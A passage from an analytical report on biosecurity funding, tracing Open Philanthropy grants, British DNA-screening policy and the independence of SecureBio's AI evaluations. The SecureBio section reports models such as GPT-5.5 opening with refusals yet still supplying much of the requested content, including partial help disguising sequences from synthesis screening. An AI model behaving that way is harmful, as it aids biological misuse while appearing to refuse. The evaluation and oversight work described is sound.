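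The idea is attractive because a funder can stop or change a dangerous experiment before anyone does it, whereas synthesis screening happens only when somebody orders DNA. The compact also reverses the usual relationship by having a nonprofit that depends on donors tell donors how to behave. But the compact is voluntary, so NTI has little power to enforce the promises. NTI designed it to be flexible so that different kinds of funder could join.

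The compact also required little of Sentinel, because most of its early grants went to policy work, screening studies and training, which seldom involve dangerous experiments. CEPI had more to review because it funds laboratory research on pathogens. The Gates Foundation, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and Wellcome, a British medical charity, give much larger sums. NTI lists all three as participants in the Bio Funders Forum, where funders compare their practices, but attending the forum does not commit them to the compact's reviews.

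## Johns Hopkins and the British policy groups, 2020 to 2026

Janika Schmitt was a fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security before she joined Sentinel Bio. Open Philanthropy was already covering much of the centre's budget through grants made in 2017 and 2019, and from 2020 it also paid for students to take degrees there. Another former Johns Hopkins fellow, Sophie Rose, went to work for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, which advised the British government on synthesis screening. CLTR did most of that work with money from smaller donors, before its first known grant from Open Philanthropy.

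### Degrees, scholarships and a smaller core grant

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,860,000 for a master's and PhD programme at the Johns Hopkins centre. Open Philanthropy said the money would support four PhD students for four years each, four master's students for one year each, a junior administrator, and faculty time for advising students. That is $93,000 per student per year, including staff costs.

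A larger grant of $3,908,161 followed in September 2022, for three years of the doctoral programme. Good Ventures describes it as paying for scholarships for PhD students planning careers related to biosecurity, and for some final projects by Doctor of Public Health students. The grant explains a vague entry for "educational degree programs" in Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2023, which is for the same sum. Good Ventures evidently paid for all three years at once.

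| Date of award | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Master's and PhD programme | $1,860,000 | up to four years |
| September 2022 | Doctoral programme | $3,908,161 | three years |
| 2023 | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemic risks | $10,000,000 | three years |
| Probably May 2023 | Health Security Scholars | $381,220 | not stated |
| June 2024 | Health Security Scholars | $86,981 | not stated |

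The Health Security Scholars programme funds early-career people to work on health security policy. Longterm Wiki's *John Hopkins Center for Health Security* gives the date of the second scholars grant. The five awards total about $16.2 million, nearly two fifths of it for training.

Meanwhile, the core grant shrank. The $10 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023 averages $3.3 million a year, half the yearly rate of the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy did not explain the cut. It had less money after technology shares fell in 2022 and had raised its standards for new grants, which may be why it recommended less. The centre may also have found other income and asked for less.

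The 2023 grant was due to end in 2026. In November 2025, a list of 25 biosecurity grants on Open Philanthropy's website did not include a renewal, though Open Philanthropy may have renewed the grant later or without publishing it.

### The centre's other income

The Johns Hopkins centre was founded in 1998, nearly two decades before Open Philanthropy's first grant to it. In 2005 it ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state responding to a smallpox attack. It relied largely on US government money when Open Philanthropy began funding it. Open Philanthropy helped the already reputable centre to grow and to change its priorities.

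The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Who We Are* displays the logos of 19 "funders and partners". Eight are parts of the US government, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Seven are private funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Gates Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation. The other four are the World Health Organization, Taiwan's health ministry, a Chinese university and Johns Hopkins' own Applied Physics Laboratory.

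The list has no sums or dates, and some of the 19 may be partners that never gave money. It probably also includes donors that stopped giving long ago, because Sloan is on it and Sloan's biosecurity programme ended in 2010. So although the list is good evidence that the centre has had many funders over its life, it is only weak evidence that many still fund it.

The university's own contribution is also unclear. Open Philanthropy expected part of its 2017 grant to replace money from the centre's previous backer, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which suggests that Johns Hopkins would not match that money, at least at first.

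If the centre's budget had stayed at the $8 million that Open Philanthropy forecast in 2017, Open Philanthropy's 2023 core grant would have covered about 42 per cent of it, compared with two thirds under the 2017 grant. Adding the doctoral money would raise the share to about 58 per cent. The true share is probably lower if the centre has grown since 2017, and higher if the smaller core grant forced it to shrink.

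The funders of the centre's policy work on AI and biology since 2023 are harder to identify. AI is not mentioned in any of Open Philanthropy's five notices. The 2023 core grant is still the most likely source, because it began in the right year and was broad enough to cover the subject. The $1,076,000 that an unnamed donor gave on Sentinel Bio's advice could have paid for some of the work, and so could a federal agency. No AI company appears among the 19 logos, which is weak evidence against industry funding.

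### How the Centre for Long-Term Resilience pays its staff

CLTR is registered as Alpenglow Group Limited, a company formed in November 2019. British law lets small companies omit income from their published accounts, and CLTR's turnover is not public. But Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited* summarises the balance sheet, which gives some indication of CLTR's income.

On 30 November 2024 CLTR had £3.84 million in the bank, £1.08 million more than a year earlier, and its staff had grown from eight to 15. Its net assets were only £272 because it also had liabilities of about £3.93 million. This probably doesn't indicate financial trouble, since a British organisation can record an unspent grant as a liability and count it as income only when it does the work. An American charity in the same position might have reported a large surplus.

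Open Philanthropy had made its first known grant to CLTR three months before that date. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes £4 million of general support over three years, for work on both AI and biosecurity. The money seems to be arriving in instalments. If Open Philanthropy had paid it all at once, CLTR would have had to spend nearly £3 million that year, a lot for an organisation of its size, for its cash to rise by so little.

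Open Philanthropy also promised to match donations to CLTR from other donors, up to another £3 million. Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024) announced both offers that October. The match gave other donors a reason to contribute, but it could not widen CLTR's funder base very far. Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million of the £10 million in new money if CLTR raised the full £3 million elsewhere, and a larger share if it raised less.

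CLTR's earlier money came from other funders. It had about £2.76 million in the bank in November 2023, nine months before Open Philanthropy's award. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on CLTR, it had received over $2.8 million by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Powoki Foundation and an unnamed private foundation. Founders Pledge recommended CLTR to its members in August 2023. In 2024 a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, gave CLTR $150,000 for policy advice on biosecurity and AI.

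These donors were legally separate from Open Philanthropy, but most came from the same movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and the Infrastructure Fund regrants money from other donors. CLTR therefore had several donors before 2024, but they did not necessarily have different points of view.

### Other British groups

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, studies dangers from both AI and biology. Tallinn co-founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, so he has supported both British groups most active on the government's biosecurity strategy. CSER's grants pass through the university, so it is difficult to tell who paid for its biosecurity work.

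The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned RAND Europe, the British arm of RAND, to find out how many British DNA suppliers and laboratories had adopted the government's screening guidance, and what stopped the others. RAND Europe's parent organisation has received large gifts from Open Philanthropy, but the British government paid for this study under contract and chose its question.

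### From a workshop to government guidance

The guidance that RAND Europe is studying came out in October 2024 and is the best-documented British policy in this field. Officials began planning the wider strategy behind it well before the nonprofits commented on that strategy. The government published its first biological security strategy in July 2018, announced a revision in March 2021, and asked the public for evidence in February 2022. The questions, in its *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), covered surveillance, laboratory standards and lessons from Covid, but did not mention synthetic DNA.

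The UK government received 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations. Charities and other nonprofits made up 9 per cent of the 118, or about 11, while universities and research organisations made up 46 per cent. Most respondents wrote about natural disease. Some warned that hostile actors could exploit easier access to DNA synthesis and wanted regulators to oversee it. The government's summary does not identify these respondents, so the idea could have come from a nonprofit, a university or a DNA company.

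CSER's researchers had other priorities. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) called for a national body to coordinate biological security, better education for scientists, a larger role for academics and civil society, and more attention to climate change and environmental damage. A parliamentary committee had proposed such a body, a national biosecurity centre, in December 2020, and CLTR had taken up the proposal in 2021, although the government had already rejected it.

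The new strategy appeared on 12 June 2023. It included a lead minister, a senior official responsible for biosecurity and a Biosecurity Leadership Council of outside experts, but not the national centre. A few days later, in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) welcomed several commitments that matched their organisations' recommendations. The group, from CLTR, CSER and IBBIS, had contributed through the call for evidence and later meetings with officials. They traced the Leadership Council to a 2019 submission and the external audit system to CLTR's 2021 report.

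These matches are real, but it is the nonprofits themselves who present them as successes. Other respondents had also asked for clear accountability and better access to outside experts, and Covid had given ministers their own reasons to want both.

The strategy included a warning that DNA synthesis "could also be deliberately misused to build new pathogens", which The Stack's *Far from watertight* quotes. Rose and colleagues urged the government to go further and formally commit to exploring regulation that would require DNA companies and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to screen sequences and customers.

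In October 2023, CLTR ran a workshop for DSIT on screening, with people from universities, government and industry. Nelson and Rose's *Report launch* later set out four stages for the government to follow.

| Stage that CLTR recommended | What the government had done by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish guidance on screening and on reporting suspicious orders | Published voluntary guidance in October 2024 |
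| Provide databases and other resources for screening | Encouraged universities, companies and think tanks to develop a database |
| Pay for or encourage performance standards and tests of screening tools | Welcomed standards and asked others to improve screening methods |
| Make screening a legal requirement, with financial incentives | Considering legislation |

The guidance follows the first stage closely. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) asks suppliers to verify who their customers are, check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA), and report suspicious orders to the police. This threshold is much lower than the 200 base pairs in the American guidance of 2010. The British guidance also covers benchtop machines, as Rose and colleagues had wanted.

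However, American officials had already updated their own guidance, which CLTR's workshop discussed, and the White House published a further framework in April 2024. British officials could have written much the same text after reading these documents. The order of the stages is also weak evidence, because governments often try guidance before they legislate.

In the second stage, the government did not do what CLTR wanted. CLTR had asked the state to provide screening databases so that suppliers would not bear the cost. DSIT left the job to others, and the consortium that IBBIS hosts has since done much of this work with philanthropic money and members' fees.

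Nonprofit staff could also influence the guidance from inside. When Rose and Piers Millett, the head of IBBIS, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 30 April 2024, a committee member introduced them both as members of the new Leadership Council. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Millett said the council had been advising on gene synthesis screening, including how to balance security with innovation. He did not say what advice he had given or whether officials took it. Without the guidance drafts and council minutes, nobody outside government can tell which parts came from nonprofits. The fairest reading is that CLTR and IBBIS probably helped to shape the guidance and may have hastened it, but that officials were already considering the subject and had an American model to draw on.

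Open Philanthropy can claim even less direct credit. It awarded its grant to CLTR in August 2024, ten months after the workshop and two months before the guidance appeared. CLTR's earlier donors must have paid for most of its contribution, unless DSIT paid for the workshop. Open Philanthropy had contributed indirectly by funding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Cassidy Nelson, later CLTR's head of biosecurity policy, worked on a submission to the 2019 parliamentary inquiry. For that submission, fifteen experts met for four hours and cut 46 ideas to eight.

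CLTR has kept pressing for the final stage. It published a study of the costs and benefits of screening in December 2025 and presented it to DSIT the next month. Lord Vallance, a science minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that DSIT "regularly engages" CLTR, which sits on one of its advisory panels, but he made no promise to legislate (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August, officials' growing concern about AI had led ministers to consider changing the law to require suppliers to check that their customers were legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

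Nonprofits have argued for a legal duty to screen for years, and one would also suit some companies. Rose told the Lords that suppliers had told CLTR it would help them, because it would stop competitors from saving money by not screening and would make it easier to ask customers awkward questions.

### What training money buys

Rose's career shows why a donor might prefer to fund people rather than projects. A project grant produces a report or a piece of software, while a fellowship or a degree produces someone who may spend decades in the field and can take what they learned into a government department, a company or another nonprofit. Rose took her training from Baltimore to London, and Schmitt took hers to a donor. Rose had been at CLTR for about two years by April 2024, so her fellowship probably fell in the period when Open Philanthropy was funding much of the Johns Hopkins centre's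 work.

Open Philanthropy had this effect in mind from the start. In 2017 it credited the centre with developing people who had gone on to other posts, particularly in the US government. Those people trained before Open Philanthropy's money arrived, so it was paying to expand something that already worked. It has since spread the same approach to other institutions. Five of the 25 awards on its November 2025 list went wholly or partly to fellowships. One of the five, $6,530,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, also covered that group's policy work and running costs.

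Funding training, which donors call field-building, also addresses the complaint that Open Philanthropy was drawing scarce experts away from other biosecurity work, because it increases the number of experts. It gives the donor less control than a project grant would, because the donor can't dictate what advice graduates will give ministers ten years later.

But doctoral funding takes years to produce results. PhD students who began in autumn 2020 and took four years would have finished in 2024, when the British government was already completing its guidance. Most of this money cannot yet have had much effect on policy, and the short fellowships have had more time to show results.

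Funding for training could narrow opinion even after the grant ends. Filippa Lentzos warned in 2019 that people who train to study one danger will go on seeing it, and the choice of students can add to the problem. A post by BiosecurityMaven23 on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Applications now open for Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security doctoral programs*, advertised the places funded by Open Philanthropy. The forum's readers already tend to share the donor's concerns. This is only one advertisement, and the university will have advertised the places elsewhere, but a donor that pays for the degrees and recruits from its own movement may end up training people who already agree with it.

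The Lords hearing gives some support to this worry. Both witnesses that morning came from nonprofits with overlapping donors, and they had written the 2023 response to the strategy together. Millett said that he agreed with everything Rose had just said. In November 2024 a Piers Millett, almost certainly the same man, became a director of CLTR. The peers heard other witnesses in other sessions, but on this subject they heard largely the same view from both witnesses.

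But Rose's evidence to them was measured, and showed no sign that her training had taught her to exaggerate the danger. She cited the experiments by RAND and OpenAI which found that chatbots gave little help in planning an attack, and she did not expect an undergraduate biologist to be able to engineer a more dangerous virus. She thought it was too early to regulate AI models for biological risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also thought it was too early to regulate AI tools built for biology, and recommended voluntary guidelines because the risks were not yet well enough understood.

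The influence shows more clearly in the choice of subject. Rose said that her work at CLTR had narrowed over the previous year to the deliberate misuse of biology, mostly synthesis screening and the overlap between AI and the life sciences. The British respondents of 2022 had mostly written about natural disease. CSER's researchers, who worked in a university alongside ecologists and zoologists, had wanted the strategy to cover climate change as well. A government that consults all of them will hear a wide range of concerns, but CLTR had a unit of full-time policy staff near Whitehall to follow up its proposals. Academics who write submissions between other duties usually have no such staff.

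## SecureBio and the question of who pays evaluators, 2022 to 2026

When Sophie Rose spoke to the House of Lords in April 2024, she could cite only a few experiments on whether AI models help people plan biological attacks. SecureBio has since become one of the main organizations testing models for that danger, and several AI companies have let it examine new models or paid for its services. In 2023, almost all of its income came from gifts. By 2026, it was selling services to companies whose models it tested, and it had accepted $17.2 million from a foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, one of those companies.

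### Six awards from Open Philanthropy

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist behind the 2023 classroom exercise with chatbots, co-founded SecureBio in 2022. Jeff Kaufman left Google that year to join its early warning project and now leads its Detection division. The division sequences all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can find a pathogen nobody thought to look for. A separate AI division tests models.

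Open Philanthropy dates its first support for SecureBio to November 2022, the month FTX, SecureBio's other large early backer, collapsed. Open Philanthropy's staff had probably begun looking into SecureBio before the collapse, though the news may have hurried them.

Open Philanthropy first listed the next award, for early warning, at $340,000 and had raised it to $570,000 by October 2024. Tax records show Good Ventures paying $507,000, a sum between the two, perhaps because it added the money in stages. That now looks more likely than a typing error.

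| Award | Date | Amount | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity research, three years | November 2022 | $1,420,937 | Not specified |
| Pathogen early warning | Raised by October 2024 | $570,000 | Detection |
| General support, three years | November 2024 | $4,000,000 | Either |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | February 2025 | $3,430,000 | Detection |
| Study of experts working as a group | March 2025 | $37,000 | AI |
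| Dashboard of AI models' biology scores | Not stated | $18,550 | AI |

The six awards total about $9.5 million. Open Philanthropy restricted $4 million of this to Detection and $55,550 to AI. SecureBio could have spent the other $5.4 million on either, so the AI division's share could be from 0.6 to 58 per cent of the total.

There may also be a seventh award. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of the AI division's work in 2025, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) mention a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving. Only the $4 million award in the table could be the same grant. But Open Philanthropy made that award in 2024, to the whole organisation, whereas Mueller and Donoughe describe money that their team secured in 2025 and that let it hire and plan further ahead. A separate grant seems slightly more likely, but the review gives no amount or exact date, so adding it to the total could count the same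 money twice.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as isolating a virus, altering its genes or working out why an experiment failed. Many draw on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up through lab work and seldom write down. SecureBio chose methods that people could misuse but left out openly hazardous material. It also left out general molecular biology techniques, which it covers in another test.

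To score a point, a model or person must select all the correct statements in a list and none of the incorrect ones. A list of five statements, for example, allows 32 answers, so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

The first results appeared in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the experts on questions from each expert's own field.

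Later models have done even better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to beat every expert who took the test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second.

| Test-taker | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, with internet access | 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | about 61% |

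The two newest scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and exclude questions the models refused. SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. The scores therefore measure a model's knowledge, which may be much more than an ordinary user can get from it.

Models may learn to spot the right answers on any published test from clues in the wording. SecureBio has written a second version of the test that makes such shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on that too, which suggests that its high score on the original was not mainly due to shortcuts.

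One complaint about the 2023 studies was that chatbots only repeated what anyone could find on Google, but the experts who took this test could use Google and still did much worse than the models. The test does not measure how much a chatbot helps a beginner, and it does not require anyone to grow a virus. A model could explain perfectly why a cell culture died without being able to give its user the manual skill for lab work.

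Mueller and Donoughe call the link between test scores and real danger an open question. The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian donor, is now funding research on part of that question. A University of Virginia team will examine how well benchmark scores track what people can do in a biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

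The expert baseline also has a weakness, because virologists usually specialise and, in real life, ask colleagues for help. A group working together might score far above 22 per cent, which would narrow the gap between experts and models. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* gives this as the reason for the $37,000 award.

### Who paid to build the test and how companies came to use it

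The $37,000 was for the study of expert groups, not the test. The money for the test most likely came from Open Philanthropy's less restricted grants. The first, a three-year award, was running while SecureBio's staff must have been writing questions, and the $4 million came a few months before publication. The Center for AI Safety could have paid a share, but it was also an Open Philanthropy grantee. So Open Philanthropy probably covered much of the cost, perhaps without asking for the test.

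AI companies quickly began using SecureBio's tests. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited them in the safety documents for major models. Speakers at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing also referred to the Virology Capabilities Test. A company that wants to show it has checked for biological dangers can use an existing test, with scores from human experts, instead of recruiting virologists to write its own.

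SecureBio then began to license its tests to several companies. It also sold or gave them other help, such as checking the quality of their own tests and measuring how human experts perform on them. This help included training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which companies used to decide what to remove from their models' training text.

This last service creates a conflict of interest that has received less attention than the question of who pays SecureBio. If SecureBio helps a company choose what to leave out of a model's training data and later tests that model, it is partly assessing its own work. Accountants have a similar conflict when they audit books they helped prepare. The conflict alone does not justify ending the service, because filtering may prevent more misuse than another test would. But readers of an assessment should know whether SecureBio helped build the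 safeguards it describes.

### Grants from companies and contracts with governments

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, contributed to it alongside Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, first managed the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, the companies' own association, took over.

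The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio as one of 11 groups, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. SecureBio's share is not public, but an equal split would have given each group at least $450,000. Its project was to test whether AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, could complete work that might enable large-scale harm. Mueller and Donoughe mention further grants from the Forum, including one for research on operational security.

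Company money that passes through a fund of this kind threatens independence less than a direct fee does, because no single company decides who gets it. That protection weakened when management of the fund moved from Meridian, an intermediary between the companies and the researchers, to the Forum, which belongs to the companies. They now have a more direct say over money for the people who test them.

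Governments are newer customers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, gave SecureBio a research contract on biology. In February 2026 SecureBio (2026) announced a second contract, from the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. SecureBio will work for three years in a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group in California. It will supply existing tests, including the virology one, write new ones to fill gaps, and compare models with human experts.

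SecureBio did not announce the amount of either contract. FAR.AI and another consortium member, Nemesys Insights, had each won money from the AI Safety Fund in the same round as SecureBio. A fourth member, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was another Open Philanthropy grantee. The European Commission is an independent payer, but it is buying from groups that donors and AI companies had already supported. Avoiding those groups would have been hard, because few others knew how to do the work.

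### The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million

In August 2026 Kaufman announced that the OpenAI Foundation was giving Detection $17.2 million, nearly twice the total of Open Philanthropy's six published awards. Detection had asked for one year of funding. It would use the money to expand its monitoring and get results much faster.

The talks had begun 15 months earlier, when Kaufman met Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Kaufman shared his notes with colleagues, who mainly replied that OpenAI might start by not building models that could help people create pandemics. He thought they had a point but continued the talks, because other companies would have kept building such models even if OpenAI had stopped. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. Shavit and Zaremba later moved from the company to the foundation and continued the discussions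 there.

The foundation is legally separate from the company, but its endowment is a stake of roughly a quarter in the company, and the two have almost the same board. A safety report that damaged OpenAI's business could therefore reduce the foundation's wealth. Meanwhile, SecureBio's AI division was testing OpenAI's models, and Kaufman openly asked whether that division might soften its criticism to help Detection win more funding.

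SecureBio and the foundation took several precautions. SecureBio's Detection and AI divisions have separate leaders, budgets and projects. Detection keeps the grant in its own account, and the terms forbid spending any of it on AI work. Nobody in Detection reviews the AI division's reports before publication. The foundation has no formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about any model. Shavit asked to see SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough. Kaufman promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone used the grant to pressure the AI division.

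These measures deal well with open interference, but they cannot remove the interest the two divisions share as parts of one organisation. Whoever is SecureBio's executive director, a post Ben Mueller held in early 2026, must care about the finances of both. The divisions also work together, and in 2025 the AI team helped build a tool that sorts through suspicious genetic sequences found by Detection. If they do this again, someone will have to decide whether the foundation's money can pay for it.

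Kaufman thought a gradual drift towards generosity was more likely than an explicit demand. He also thought the grant was a weaker tie than the existing payments from AI companies, which typically pay for SecureBio's tests of their models. OpenAI, for example, had paid for the testing of GPT-5.5. These payments go straight to the division that writes the report.

A critic replied online that mentioning this problem did nothing to fix it, and that OpenAI could have shown more respect for SecureBio's independence by funding it for several years. The second point is a good one, since a group with one year of funding will soon have to ask for more. Kaufman answered that he had requested only one year, which might have been a mistake. He estimated that refusing money linked to OpenAI would have delayed Detection's work by about six months. If Detection had also refused money from Anthropic's employees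 and from Coefficient Giving, it would probably have had to shrink a great deal or do work it considered less useful.

That answer weakens the case for blaming SecureBio but supports the critics' larger complaint. By Kaufman's own account, almost everyone willing to pay for this kind of early warning had some tie to an AI company.

His greatest worry about the foundation's grant was that OpenAI could cite it as proof that the company takes pandemics seriously, and so escape pressure to take costlier precautions. He thought the grant was too small to make OpenAI relax its safeguards, because the company cares far more about legal risks and its reputation. Earlier detection would limit the damage from some attacks but would not prevent the others.

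### What SecureBio published about OpenAI's models

Kaufman's best evidence for the AI division's independence is its report on GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, when the foundation was still considering the grant. Staff throughout SecureBio, including the leaders of the AI division, knew about the application.

The report criticized GPT-5.5 for sometimes refusing a dangerous request, offering a harmless-sounding alternative and then including much of what the user had asked for. In one set of protein-redesign tasks, the model opened with a refusal every time SecureBio asked it to plan the work, but its answers still earned marks. When it refused to help disguise a sequence from synthesis screening, it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. A company that counted only refusals would have thought its model much safer than it was.

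SecureBio published damaging findings about OpenAI when silence might have seemed worth millions of dollars. This is evidence against the crudest version of the accusation, that SecureBio's conclusions were for sale.

The report is weaker evidence against the gradual drift that Kaufman feared, because nobody can see what SecureBio would have written with no grant pending. Its opening summary calls the model's refusals "relatively robust" and leaves the false refusals to be described further down. SecureBio may have judged the problem less important than Kaufman did. It had also tested the model with OpenAI's outer filters off, and those might have caught many of the answers. But a worried reader could take the summary as a sign of softness, and nobody can tell from the text alone which reading is right.

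The grant became public only in August, so outside readers of the GPT-5.5 report presumably did not know that OpenAI's foundation was weighing a large gift to SecureBio. Unlike SecureBio's staff, they could not allow for the conflict when they judged the report.

The next assessment was mixed in the same way. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by SecureBio's AI division, found that the model refused only 66 per cent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90 per cent. But the introduction says that SecureBio's analysis should "help OpenAI continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk" of biological misuse, which assumes that OpenAI's models already lessen it.

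The report on GPT-6.2 Astra is more reassuring, because SecureBio wrote it after the foundation had made the grant. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. With the outer filters off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests to help evade synthesis screening, though earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so ordinary users were probably never exposed. The model's own refusals still matter, because people sometimes find ways round the filters and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

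In this case, a tester found a fault in a company's model, and the company corrected it before release. This is a strong practical argument for letting evaluators work closely with companies, regardless of who pays them.

### Rules for evaluators

SecureBio has published the rules its AI division follows. It sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it promises to disclose which in every public report. It will not accept payment that depends on the results. Companies can read a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they are not allowed to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. This version of the rules refers to the GPT-5.6 assessment, so it may have been written after the GPT-5.5 test.

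SecureBio has other rules to protect its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether a model does worse on them than on the shared questions, which would suggest that the model had already seen the shared ones. It gives companies overall scores instead of marks for each question, so that they cannot train a model to pass.

Many of these rules come from AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the Forum, objects that evaluators need only state whether they work for the company at the time of the test. Someone who left the company last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully say no. He points out that scientific journals usually ask about the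 past several years, and that PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

His examples come from other evaluators, but the same gap matters for SecureBio. A pending grant, like a pending job offer, may affect someone's judgement before any money arrives. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, but a specific question about pending grants would make them harder to overlook.

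Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a different rule. It asks companies to pay a fair market price for evaluations but refuses grants and investments from them, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. That rule would have barred the OpenAI Foundation's gift if the foundation and the company count as one organisation, and they probably should, since their boards are nearly the same.

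Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that OpenAI employees supplied 6 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees 32 per cent, all as unrestricted gifts. It had carried out no paid evaluations. SecureBio promises in its published principles to make disclosures in each report, but not to publish a yearly figure. An annual percentage would be more useful to outsiders, who could then see how much SecureBio would lose if one company stopped paying.

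The AI Evaluator Forum wants stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, it says such groups should have no other significant commercial business with the company. SecureBio might then have to give up its licences and data work with a company before placing staff there. The condition covers commercial business, so it would not clearly apply to a charitable gift from a company's foundation.

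### The payers' incentives

Company payment has the most obvious flaw, because the company hopes for a good result and can hire another evaluator next time. But Kaufman thought fees mattered less than access. An AI company decides which outsiders can test an unreleased model, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Testers often get only a short time because the company wants to release the model, or they get a version whose safeguards block answers it could otherwise give. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company's permission to test the next model, so replacing company money with donations would leave the stronger incentive to please the company in place.

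Donors have less reason than AI companies to want a flattering report. A donor who gives because they fear a man-made pandemic may even prefer alarming results, and a group that kept finding little danger might struggle to renew its grant. Some donors also have financial ties to AI companies, such as Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, whose models SecureBio tests. Those ties create an opposing incentive to prefer reassuring results, but the two incentives may not cancel out.

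In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks such ties make the whole arrangement suspect. He writes that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that check on oil companies. He thinks good intentions do not resolve this conflict, because the public has to find the evaluators believable. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) had reported in September that some evaluators faced attacks for their closeness to effective altruism.

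The comparison with oil is fair as a test of public trust, but it is a weaker guide to what evaluators will find, since SecureBio's record includes several findings unwelcome to OpenAI. Bak-Coleman could reply that readers should not have to study an evaluator's record to know whether to trust it, and that in other industries they usually don't have to.

Governments have no product to sell, and they could require companies to open their models to testers. Kaufman considered such a law the best available remedy, though an imperfect one. Government contracts would also put pressure on evaluators, because ministers may want to protect a national industry or avoid admitting that they approved something dangerous, and a new administration can cancel a programme. An evaluator that depends on one agency might become as wary of offending officials as others are of offending companies.

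The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing their auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign one to each model. An auditor could then publish unfavorable results without worrying about whether the company would hire it again. The plan relies on a federal agency, and the proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made such agencies less independent of politics. Because joining would be voluntary, the companies with the most to hide might stay out.

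None of this would help Detection. AI companies have a reason to pay for tests of their own models, but nobody has a similar reason to pay for sampling wastewater for a pathogen that may never appear. That work will need gifts or public money even if governments settle how to pay for AI testing.

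## Whether new donors widened the funder base in 2026

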